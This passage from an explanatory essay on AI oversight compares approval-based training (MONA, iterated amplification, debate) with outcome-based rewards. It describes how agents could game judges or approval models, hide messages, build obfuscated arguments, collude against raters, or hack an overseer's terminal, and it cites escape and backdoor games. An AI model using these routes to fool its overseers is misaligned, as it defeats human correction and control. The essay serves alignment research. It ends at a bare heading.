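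Informed oversight is especially important for MONA, which relies on overseers to judge single steps. Farquhar and colleagues don't know how small those steps would have to be for strongly superhuman agents.

### Would the agent simply learn to please its judges?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in a comment on the MONA blog post how the method would work for a general-purpose agent that uses a computer. He imagined a training run with a trillion small actions of about ten tokens each. For every action, AI models would spend 10,000 tokens debating and judging how good it looked, without seeing its consequences. He worried that the agent would learn actions that look good to the judges but don't accomplish anything.

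Shah replied that the answer depends on the kind of failure, but he saw little reason to expect such a weak agent to outwit its judge. He thought an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a language model, could rate the actions without a debate. Because the overseer would see the screen after each click, as in the restaurant example, Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He didn't say how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

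He also suggested larger steps, each containing perhaps 100 of Kokotajlo's actions, which would greatly reduce the computation needed for oversight. In Kokotajlo's version, the judges produce 1,000 tokens for every token the agent produces. With steps 100 times as large and the same amount of debate per step, they would produce only 10. But they would have to judge about 1,000 tokens of activity at once, so a trick could more easily fit within a single step.

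Another reader argued that if an overseer model can judge clicks on a restaurant's website, it could simply choose the clicks itself. MONA becomes interesting when the agent has better ideas than its overseer. Shah doubted it was that simple, because someone would already have released such a product if it were, but he agreed that restaurant bookings aren't the most interesting case. His reply to Kokotajlo is convincing when a weak agent makes visible mistakes, but the informed oversight problem remains when the agent has better ideas than its overseer.

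### How well people judge single steps

Recent studies of AI agents suggest that people can judge a finished task more easily than the steps leading to it. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students reviewed recordings of agents that operate phones. On average, pairs of reviewers agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports agreement of 89.2% to 98.6% on whether three computer-using agents had fully completed their tasks.

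People agree much less about where a failed run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students studied failed runs and named the step responsible. They had the complete history and knew the outcome. In the 310 cases where the researchers could compare two people's answers:

- 40.3% of the pairs named exactly the same step.
- 50.3% named steps no more than five apart.
- 38.1% named steps more than 20 apart.

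This gives some support to Ngo's view that people recognize good outcomes more easily than the actions that lead to them. But 40.3% is well above chance, because two people picking at random from a long run would almost never name the same step. The students might also have agreed that two steps were both mistakes and differed only about which one caused the failure. An overseer who gives approval can rate both steps low without settling that question, but has to do so without the hindsight that the students had.

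*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) splits the judgment into questions closer to those such an overseer must answer. For every step, a judge decides which subgoal it serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. These judgments are difficult because a run can last hundreds of steps, and what a step achieves depends on what came before.

Showing the overseer the next screen helps only with errors that are visible on it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, annotators marked the step that caused a failure and the first step where the failure became visible. If several steps lie between the two, Shah's overseer may approve the original error and everything that builds on it.

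Some bad steps can't be detected from the result. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers checked AI agents that work together on industrial tasks. They had particular trouble with runs in which an agent began with sound reasoning and then used an inappropriate tool, especially if the answer happened to be right. An overseer who rates the step before seeing the answer can't be misled by a lucky result, but still has to know that the tool was wrong.

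## Amplification as the answer to limited overseers

An overseer who can't tell whether an agent picked the right tool could ask someone who knows the tool. Amplification extends this idea by giving the overseer AI assistants, time and a way to split hard questions into easier ones. If this help keeps the overseer more capable than the agent, people could approve or reject actions that nobody could judge alone. Critics doubt that enough thinking can be split up this way and warn that an agent may fool the assistants too.

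### The training loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training method called iterated amplification. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an essay critical of the approach, condenses the method into one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is a human and A[n] is the current agent. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the human working with many copies of that agent, and Distil trains a faster agent on what the slow team produces. If the team produces approval, one round goes like this:

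1. A person and several copies of the current agent form the overseer.
2. A new agent proposes actions. For each one, the person asks the copies questions, reads their answers and gives a rating.
3. Training reinforces the actions with high ratings.
4. Copies of the new agent become the assistants in the next round.

At first the assistants can't help, so the person does all the work. The agent gradually learns to answer the questions a person can answer alone. The person can then leave those questions to assistants and focus on combining the answers, which lets the team handle slightly harder questions.

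Shah told Ngo that this kind of training aims for an agent that surpasses people but never its own overseer. Suppose an unaided person can judge actions up to difficulty 10, a person with assistants can judge actions two levels harder than one assistant can, and training loses one level because the new agent learns imperfectly.

| Round | Overseer's level | New agent's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (person alone) | 9 |
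| 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 |
| 4 | 13 | 12 |

From the third round on, the agent is more capable than an unaided person but still one level below its overseer. If teamwork added only one level, the loss in training would cancel the gain and the agent would stay at level 9. People train an agent instead of using the overseer directly because the overseer may need hours for a decision that the agent can make in a second.

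### Approving one risky software change

Suppose an agent that maintains an online shop proposes a change to the payment software. The overseer is a manager who can't read code, so the manager puts four questions to assistants:

- **What does the change do?** If the payment company doesn't answer a request within two seconds, the shop sends the request again.
- **How useful is it?** About one payment in 100 now fails because the answer is late, and most of these would go through.
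- **What could go wrong?** The payment company may already have charged the customer, who would then pay twice.
- **Can the shop undo it?** Removing the code takes a minute, but staff would have to refund every double charge.

The assistant with the third question needs to know how likely a double charge is, so it passes two smaller questions to other copies. One copy reads the payment company's documentation and finds that the company ignores a repeated request if it has the same ID number as the original. Another copy reads the new code and finds that it creates a new ID number each time it sends a request. The assistant concludes that double charges are likely.

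The manager decides that a few recovered sales aren't worth charging customers twice, and rates the change at 0.1. The agent then proposes a version that reuses the ID number, and after the same questions, the manager rates it at 0.9. Nobody had to run either version or wait for complaints. But if no assistant had thought of double charges, the manager would have approved the first version.

Christiano and colleagues give a larger example, a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Data on outcomes take ten years to arrive, so an AI would learn from them very slowly. An overseer can instead ask which design is more useful, what each costs and what might go wrong. The overseer can then split the question about usefulness into questions about particular routes, likely passenger numbers and expected delays. The overseer's foresight then comes from many small estimates, and people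 decide how much each one matters.

### Imitating the overseer or seeking its approval

The idealized tree of people in Demski's example is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", because everyone in it can consult others who work the same way, without limit. One form of amplification approaches HCH in theory, but another doesn't.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers questions with the help of a model M. In imitative amplification, M learns to give the answer Amp(M) would give, while in approval-based amplification it learns to give the answer Amp(M) would rate highest.

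With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitation leads to HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. Approval instead leads to a tree in which people consult models that try to maximize the approval of the human-and-model team below them. Hubinger finds it much harder to say anything reassuring about this second tree, because any of its models might have learned to game the ratings it receives.

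In the shop, an agent that seeks approval gains by adding a false note that double charges are impossible, if the manager believes it. An agent that imitates the overseer gains nothing from the note, because it writes the change the overseer would have written. Hubinger prefers imitation mainly for this reason, and the same concern about seeking approval applies to MONA. The problem can also compound, because an agent that has learned to mislead one overseer then assists the next.

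Imitation may produce a less capable model, though, because approval can reward good ideas that nobody in HCH would have had. Approval can also reward useless ideas that sound convincing. Hubinger mentions a compromise in which the person decides what to do before seeing the model's answer, then rates how close the two are. This would lead back to HCH, but the person could no longer reward the model for having a better idea.

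### Debaters that argue over each step

Debate is another way to help an overseer. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Shah described the judge and one debater together as the overseer of the other debater.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use the example of a large software change to show how a debate can narrow down a question. A reviewing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value. The AI that wrote the code defends the function by going through it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which relies on a software library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A human judge then only has to check the version number.

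In a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, sketched a similar system for language models that reason through many steps before they answer. A human rater sees a problem, its intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps. AI debaters argue about which step is better until the rater is convinced. A debater might point out that a step sounds insightful but only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that an irrelevant step may contain a hidden message.

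A judge model learns to imitate the rater, and the debaters learn to convince the judge. The judge's scores then train MONA's approval model. People rate steps throughout training, so the judge can keep up as the agent changes. Biddulph would tell raters to value clarity as well as progress. They should rate a leap they can't follow below several clear steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap is correct.

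Biddulph thinks the system is fairly safe for agents that are less than superhuman and reason for under a million tokens. Beyond some point, raters may become so confused that their choices no longer reflect real progress. Even so, Biddulph expects that an agent could more easily trick people about the result of a weeks-long task than about one step.

In the sketch, raters see an intended solution, but nobody has one for an unsolved research problem. Kokotajlo had also suggested using copies of the agent as the debaters and the judge. These copies might cooperate against the rater, a risk that Biddulph also mentions.

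### Why not let the better overseer set rewards?

Ngo considered iterated amplification an important line of research, but he saw no reason why an amplified overseer should give approval instead of rewards. With rewards, an overseer that had misjudged an action could correct the mistake after seeing the results, and ordinary RL would pass the correction back to the action. The overseer could also put less effort into each judgment. This could save a lot of resources, because Ngo expected evaluation to use far more of them than any other part of amplification.

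Shah again answered that small errors in rewards do more damage than small errors in approval. If the shop's overseer rewarded the agent each month for a low number of recorded payment failures, ordinary RL would reinforce a change that stopped the software from recording some failures, as long as nobody noticed it. But an overseer asked to approve that change in advance would see little point in it.

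Ngo's proposal is therefore most attractive if amplification leaves almost no errors for the agent to exploit. Approval would be safer in that case too, so the choice would depend on cost. If amplified overseers still make mistakes, the reason for cutting off later rewards still applies.

Hubinger pointed out that the question doesn't arise for imitative amplification. The agent already receives a complete answer to copy, so turning the comparison into a reward adds nothing.

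### Thinking that may not come apart

Amplification works only if assistants can do useful parts of a task separately. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems*, which invited others to find flaws in his approach, lists the possibility that they can't among the problems that could be fatal. Hubinger gives the example of sudden insight. If hard problems require it and a tree of people can't reproduce it, agents that imitate the tree won't be able to compete with other AI.

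Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, made this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines assistants who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. They might do it by following the rules of a program that none of them understands. But then they couldn't tell whether the program served a good purpose, so their good intentions wouldn't protect anyone.

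Yudkowsky compares this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. If the replies include a restaurant order, the person's taste in food doesn't affect the order.

Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts don't automatically make a trustworthy whole. He argued that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimization, and that researchers could try to combine weak agents without introducing those kinds. He expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He wanted to settle the disagreement by testing simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

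Christiano and colleagues add that splitting a task can be useful even when it is very inefficient. If ten copies of an agent do only 10% better than one copy, training can use the difference. The trained agent doesn't have to split the task itself, since it learns from the team's answers and may find its own way to reach them. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but the team must still outperform a single copy by more than training loses. Splitting the task also doesn't help when an action works for reasons nobody can find, because the copies then have no reasons to explain.

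Yudkowsky's other main objection is about approval itself. If something learns to win high ratings from people of below-average intelligence who have one day to think, and it is much smarter than they are, he expects it to manipulate them. Christiano's approach tries to avoid this by keeping each overseer slightly smarter than the agent it trains.

But a smarter overseer may still miss an action's side effects. In Yudkowsky's example, it is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube and much harder to check that it does nothing else. The program might also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person wouldn't write such a program, but Yudkowsky thinks exact imitation is harder than superhuman ability. For example, a computer needs more skill to play Go exactly like a past master than to beat them.

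Language models have since become much better at imitating people, which weakens the claim that imitation is difficult. But Christiano wasn't relying on perfect imitation, and he hoped to give the overseer insight into the agent's thinking, for example by letting the agent share part of its network with a model that explains its actions. Other methods would search for situations in which the agent was likely to behave badly. He described both as hard problems. Amplification thus depends on a solution to the informed oversight problem.

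### Hidden flaws and spreading errors

Debaters and assistants can help only if someone finds the flaw in a bad argument. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many smaller claims, each hard to check. An honest opponent may know that one of them is false without being able to say which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and report that such arguments arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

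Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose different rules for the debate. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither AI can find a mistake, the estimator wins, so the prover can't win just because a flaw is well hidden.

Under the theorem's assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Later co-authors found an error in an early version of the main theorem and corrected the definition of stability. The rules sacrifice some capability for safety, since they reject some correct arguments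 that depend on every detail.

The stability condition is also relevant to Demski's concern that one error deep in the tree can affect many answers. Suppose every question splits into four, each answer at the bottom is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and the final answer is right only if all of them are. The final answer is then right 96% of the time with one level of questions, 85% with two and 53% with three. An overseer can reduce this risk by relying on several lines of evidence that each support the conclusion. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting more copies may not help.

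Christiano distinguished a deception that another assistant can correct from a threat to the overseer or an attack on the overseer's computer. An attack could register approval before the overseer consults anyone, however good the assistants are.

### Helpers trained on outcomes

Assistants could also reintroduce return estimates through the overseer. Suppose the shop's assistants learned from records of earlier software changes and how many payment failures were recorded after each one. They may have learned that the number drops when a change stops the software from recording failures. If the manager asked whether such a change was promising, an assistant would truthfully predict fewer recorded failures. If the manager trusts that prediction, the assistant takes the place of a learned critic, even though the manager never waits for an outcome.

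Iterated amplification in its original form avoids this because the assistants learn only from the team's own answers. Christiano and colleagues compare it with the similar methods behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, but those methods depend on an external measure of success, such as who wins the game. But developers of a real system might well want assistants that have learned from outcomes, because they would probably be more capable.

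As with an overseer who studies past runs, it matters whether assistants report how things work or only what has scored well. An assistant that learned to find bugs by running programs can report that the new code creates a new ID number, and another assistant can check this. Overseers could ask assistants for facts and explanations and decide the overall rating themselves. That wouldn't fully solve the problem, since an assistant can still influence the rating by choosing which facts to mention.

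Debate adds another outcome to pursue, which is winning. If training rewards a debater for the final verdict, its early arguments get credit for the judge's later decision, as in ordinary RL. Ngo still counted debate as myopic, because the debaters earn nothing for what happens in the world afterwards. They have no reason to tamper with the shop's records, but they can win by misleading the judge over several turns.

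### From toy problems to oversight games

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using methods like these in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments, starting with those by Christiano and colleagues in 2018.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" reports tests of iterated amplification on five artificial problems. In one, the agent sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many shuffles. The position after 20 shuffles can be found by asking where the item is after 10, then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. The agent learned to solve all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas the other agent needed tens of millions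 of correct answers.

A fixed program, rather than a person, split the questions. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split up realistic tasks. The agents also learned by imitation, so the experiment didn't test approval.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied oversight of an AI by a weaker overseer. Language models played four games in which one side tried to get past the other's oversight. Ability was measured in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind is expected to win about one game in 11. The gap in the table below is in general ability, which may translate into more or less skill at a particular game.

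| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect harmful behavior hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The estimates assume that developers bridge the gap with the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so small gaps don't guarantee success. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all three work is only 51%.

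Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better at debate, while more capable debaters weren't better at misleading them. The researchers calculated the success rates from trends in single games rather than by training a chain of models. They also told the models to behave deceptively, and deception on instruction may differ from deception learned in training.

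### Debate in training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Shah, tested debate as a way to train a model on a weaker judge's ratings in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The model wrote solutions to math problems and, in a second role, argued that the solutions were wrong. The judge, a frozen model, read both sides and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the challenger received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

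When the solver had no challenger, its ratings kept rising while its answers got worse. Adding a challenger kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy with debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers care more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because nobody can tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

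The challenger could exploit the judge too. In early tests it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the challenger from explaining complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

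Each math solution counted as a single step, so the reward hacking that debate reduced was the kind MONA doesn't prevent. The two methods could therefore complement each other. The experiment doesn't show whether debate helps a judge foresee the effects of an early step in a long project.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a challenger is useful by comparing debate, on programming and logic problems, with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed. Debate improved the weaker judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

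In the successful pairs, the challenger was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the challenger's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single criticism helped as much as a longer exchange. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but developers could check for both conditions before relying on debate.

### What happens when people judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people in total. The participants judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic.

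Reading a debate between two AI models raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from only one model, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, made no significant difference. Groups whose votes were weighted did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even with these gains, an overseer who is right 58% or 65% of the time would still approve many bad actions.

The benefit didn't clearly carry over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a gain that could easily have been chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These mixed results matter for Biddulph's sketch because a model has to stand in for the human judge in most of the training.

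The experiment also gives a reason not to fill an overseer's team with copies of one model. When similar judges discussed a case, minorities with the right answer were more likely to switch than minorities with the wrong answer. The pattern reversed in more varied groups.

People may also fail to recognize a flaw when a debater points it out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether debaters can gain an advantage by using rhetoric that exploits human biases. The test included only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed an AI judge, so it is better suited to showing that such tricks exist than to measuring how often they work.

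A person working with good AI assistants doesn't always do better than the assistants alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes CriticGPT, an AI that points out mistakes in other models' work. It helped individual people, but people working with it didn't outperform the AI alone. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. People sometimes follow the AI when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. In iterated amplification, a new agent can improve on the current one only if the person and the assistants together judge better than an assistant would alone.

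## What changes when approval is distilled into a model

Even a good team of people and assistants is too slow to rate everything an agent does in training. Kokotajlo imagined a training run with a trillion actions. At ten seconds per rating and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need about 1.4 million years to rate them all. In seven weeks, that person could rate 100,000 actions, or one in every ten million.

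Developers have to distill approval by training a fast model on the ratings people give. The arguments for approval are about human judgment, but after distillation, a model's prediction of that judgment steers the agent almost all the time.

### Where the approval ends up

Developers can distill approval into an approval model, which predicts how the overseer would rate an action. They can use its scores as rewards during training, or the agent can consult the model whenever it acts, as Christiano's Arthur consults its predictions of Hugh's ratings.

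Training can also distill approval into the agent's own policy, as in MONA. In iterated amplification, the trained agent then assists the next overseer, so the distilled approval becomes part of that overseer too. Hubinger adds that the agent can answer in the human's place on a fixed share of questions, or more often when it is confident.

An agent that consults an approval model during deployment can search for the model's mistakes for as long as it runs. A policy distilled from the approval model encounters those mistakes only during training, but it may learn to exploit them. An overseer's mistakes affect every agent it helps to train.

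### Approval models and critics compared

An approval model and a critic both turn a state and an action into a number, and an agent can use either number in the same way. They differ in what they learn from. Let h be a person's rating of action a in state s. Training typically reduces these squared errors:

- Critic: [Q(s,a) − (r + γQ(s′,a′))]²
- Approval model: [A(s,a) − h]²

The critic's target includes its own estimate for the next step, Q(s′,a′), but the approval model's target contains only the rating. The two formulas are the same if γ is 0 and the reward r is the overseer's rating, so an approval model is a critic trained on ratings, with nothing added for later steps.

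| | Learned critic | Approval model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of foresight | Later rewards, passed back step by step | The forecast behind each person's rating |
| Effect of one wrong target | Also distorts estimates for earlier steps | Also distorts ratings of similar actions |
| What corrects an overestimate | The agent tries the action and gets less reward | A person gives a new rating |

The critic does better in the last row. If it overrates an action, the agent usually tries that action, gets less reward than expected and lowers the estimate. An approval model that nobody updates will keep giving the same wrong score. But the critic is corrected using the recorded reward, so this process would never lower the 2 that the robot earns with its sensor covered.

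The approval model and the critic could learn the same numbers if the overseer were a perfect forecaster. In the proof by Farquhar and colleagues that MONA can be optimal, the ideal approval is the expected return under the best policy, which a critic also tries to estimate. The approval model is safer only if people's ratings leave out something harmful that the recorded rewards contain.

### Which safety arguments survive

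The theorem about control incentives still applies, because later states can't affect the current approval if the model sees only the current state and the proposed action. This makes a model more dependable than a person, who might be tempted to look at the result before rating the action. But the agent still gains by influencing the current rating, and during training it can try far more tricks on a model than any person would tolerate.

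Distillation weakens Turner's point about separate judgments, which relied on the approvals being partly independent. If one network gives all the approvals, a single blind spot can affect every step. In the earlier example of a plan that needs five approvals, the chance of getting all five would then be closer to one in ten than to one in 100,000.

Christiano's argument about avoiding fixed commitments depends on a live overseer who can judge new situations as they arise. A fixed approval model already gives a score for every situation, including those nobody has thought about.

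Distillation can also lose the investigation behind a rating. The manager of the online shop rated one payment change at 0.1 and another at 0.9 after assistants had read the payment company's documentation. A model trained on those ratings gets the scores but not necessarily the reasons. It may learn to favor changes that mention ID numbers, and then approve one that uses them wrongly. Developers could also train the model on the assistants' answers, but it would still need to find the relevant facts about each new change.

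After approval is distilled into a model, the agent can still fail gracefully in some cases. If the approval model receives each new screen as input, it can approve going back after a wrong click. Christiano also expected people to notice when a careless overseer had produced a careless agent, but they can do so only if they still check the agent's work.

### How outcome optimization can return

The simplest way to bring outcomes into an approval model is to train it on ratings that people give after seeing results. Like a model trained on forecasts, the finished model scores an action without access to its outcome, but its scores are estimates of what will be recorded later. Developers may want to use such ratings because, as Christiano observes in the Arbital essay, there is far more data about what actions lead to than about what users approve of. Heath used outcomes by training classifiers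 to predict intended and hacked behavior and taking the difference as approval.

Another way is to choose among approval models by their agents' results. Suppose the shop's developers train 20 models on honest forecasts, train one agent with each, and keep the model whose agent records the fewest payment failures. If one model overrates changes that stop failures from being recorded, the developers may well keep that one. This is an inference from how selection works, not a documented case. Choosing one of 20 models conveys only about as much information about outcomes as four yes-or-no answers, so the effect should be much weaker than in ordinary RL. It would grow if developers repeated the selection after every version.

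An approval model also makes it easy to drop the one-step rule. Developers could train an agent on the sum of the model's scores over a whole task, and the agent would then gain by reaching situations that the model rates generously. In the discussion under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah points out that judging individual steps and preventing later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions are separate choices.

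### Overrated and unfamiliar actions

An approval model can lead to dangerous optimization even if no outcome ever influences it. Suppose most of the robot's possible moves deserve a rating of 0.5, one deserves 0.8, and the model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The more moves the agent compares, the higher the luckiest ordinary move will score:

| Ordinary moves compared | Average score of the highest-rated one |
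|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |

The agent will usually find the good move among 10 ordinary ones, but among 10,000 it will usually pick an ordinary move that the model overrates. In this example, the mistake only wastes effort, but if some of the overrated moves are harmful, a wider search also makes harm more likely.

Random errors are a mild case, because a model may make its largest errors on actions unlike any in its training data, and a more capable agent will propose more of these. A critic of Christiano's approach objected that supervising models can't practice on the complex and dangerous plans they will eventually have to judge. Christiano asked why the planning model should cope with new situations if its supervisor can't. His reply is reasonable if both models learn in similar ways, but the planner can try many plans and needs only one that the supervisor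 misjudges.

Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* argues that a good predictor could probably infer some of what people approve of without any ratings, since a human can. One of Christiano's examples of what even a weak system could learn is that people dislike losing control. This should help with an open attempt to seize the workshop, but not much with the transparent dust guard, which looks like something people would approve of.

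### Predicting what someone will type in

Christiano was least comfortable with a version in which examples alone define approval. In this version, after Arthur has acted, Hugh can rate any action at any earlier step, including actions Arthur didn't take, and Arthur updates its model.

If Arthur is clever enough, it will learn that "approval" means whatever rating somebody eventually enters. This usually matches what Hugh thinks, but not if someone else gets access to the keyboard. More data doesn't help, because Arthur already predicts the data correctly. In a more ordinary case, a tired rater might give every long explanation 0.9, and an accurate approval model would learn to do the same.

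Christiano still thought that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the ratings. A reader objected that Arthur might take over the terminal and give itself perfect scores. In reply, Christiano separated two effects of hacking Hugh, which changes both what Arthur does and who judges it. With some invented ratings, the example looks like this:

| Action | Hugh's rating | Hacked Hugh's rating |
|---|---|---|
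| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Hack Hugh | 0.1 | 1.0 |

An agent that maximizes its next reward compares 0.8 for doing nothing with 1.0 for hacking, because it counts the change of judge as a benefit of hacking. Arthur instead compares how the same judge would rate both actions, without being sure whether that judge will be Hugh as he is now or Hugh after being hacked. If p is the probability that Hugh will be hacked, the expected rating is 0.8 − 0.7p for doing nothing and 0.1 + 0.9p for hacking, so Arthur does nothing as long as p is below about 44%.

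Above that, Arthur hacks Hugh. Arthur's belief that it will hack Hugh can therefore cause it to do so. Christiano considered this less worrying than an agent that always wants to take over, and suggested two protections. Designers can keep actions too small to contain a whole attack, and they can define approval as the rating Hugh would give if Arthur didn't take the action.

Christiano listed other ways for this version to fail. An outsider could enter false ratings, and Arthur might start acting on them as soon as it expected them. Arthur might come to believe that it lives in a simulation whose operator controls the ratings. The simplest explanation of Hugh's ratings might be a program that imitates them to influence Arthur. Christiano considered most such failures obscure, but he wouldn't have used this version where the stakes were high.

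### Turner's case against optimizing a grader

Turner sided with Shah against Ngo in 2020, but two years later he argued against building agents that aim for high approval. He objected to any design in which an actor proposes plans and tries to get the highest possible score from a grader. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, an actor that works as intended aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so it will look for plans that fool the grader.

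He compared two children. One wants to work hard, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The second child has a reason to look for ways to mislead her or to exploit errors in his mental model of her. The first may misjudge what counts as hard work, but he isn't looking for mistakes to exploit.

Demski's solution, judging each plan by the human's current standards, protects against plans that change the judge. It doesn't remove this problem, because Turner was worried about plans that fool the judge without changing their standards. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter.

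Turner thought the problem would be manageable if the agent had only a few actions to choose from, but serious if each action could be several paragraphs of text. He excluded using grades as training rewards, because a reward can shape an agent's habits without making the agent want high grades. His argument therefore applies directly to an agent that consults an approval model as it acts, but not to every agent trained with MONA.

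Shah replied that Turner was comparing a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values. Every approach uses information from people to influence what an AI aims for, and this can go slightly wrong. Developers who try to produce the hardworking child might get one who values difficulty, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. If they mistakenly reward a picture of diamonds, they may get an AI that makes pictures.

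Turner answered that values don't need to be perfect, because an agent isn't trying to find errors in its own values. Shah didn't think this settled the matter, because an AI that wants diamonds and is looking for a cheaper way to make them might accept more and more impurities until it reaches a case where its idea of a diamond is wrong.

Shah also thought a grader only had to be good enough that the agent couldn't exploit its remaining errors. He imagined one that could examine the reasoning behind a plan, and perhaps the agent's training history. It would reject plans to make the agent much smarter without also improving the grader. He expected developers to use such a grader mainly in training, and he didn't insist that the resulting agent should want high grades. Another commenter thought Turner's objections ruled out only "simple static graders".

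A frozen approval model that takes only a state and an action as input is close to being such a grader. It can't investigate a suspicious plan or improve along with the agent. Shah's reply defends capable oversight during training well, but it gives little reason to let a powerful agent search for whatever a fixed model rates highest.

### Training the evaluator on success

A natural way to improve a fixed evaluator is to let it learn which proposals work. In the discussion under the MONA blog post, a reader suggested that a trusted, weaker model should decide while a stronger model advises it. The stronger model would earn reward only when the weaker one approved its advice, and the weaker model could learn from experience which advice to follow.

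Another commenter replied that a weaker model trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept everything the stronger model proposes. Suppose the two models disagree on 30 decisions, and the stronger model's choice leads to recorded success in 25 of them. The weaker model succeeds 25 times if it always accepts that choice and 5 times if it never does, so training teaches it to accept. It then no longer blocks proposals whose harm doesn't reduce recorded success.

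The reader objected that the stronger model wouldn't care about success. If the weaker model accepted everything, the stronger one could earn full reward with impressive nonsense, and the weaker one would learn to reject it. A further reply argued that this process would end with the stronger model suggesting exactly the actions that maximize the recorded reward and the weaker one carrying them out. The recorded reward would then shape the stronger model through the weaker one's approval, much as in ordinary RL. An evaluator trained this way on the robot's faulty sensor would learn to approve of covering the sensor. The same commenter added that light training would leave the weaker model motivated partly by reward and partly by its original values, with no guarantee of how it would behave.

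The reader accepted the predicted end point for an infinitely powerful evaluator that cared only about reward, but argued that one with less RL training would still filter out ideas that people find baffling. That seems plausible for a while. A commenter replied that they would feel safer with light training than heavy training, but "not a lot safer". They hoped that MONA would work with an evaluator that had no RL training, and saw a little training as something to try if it didn't.

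### Remedies

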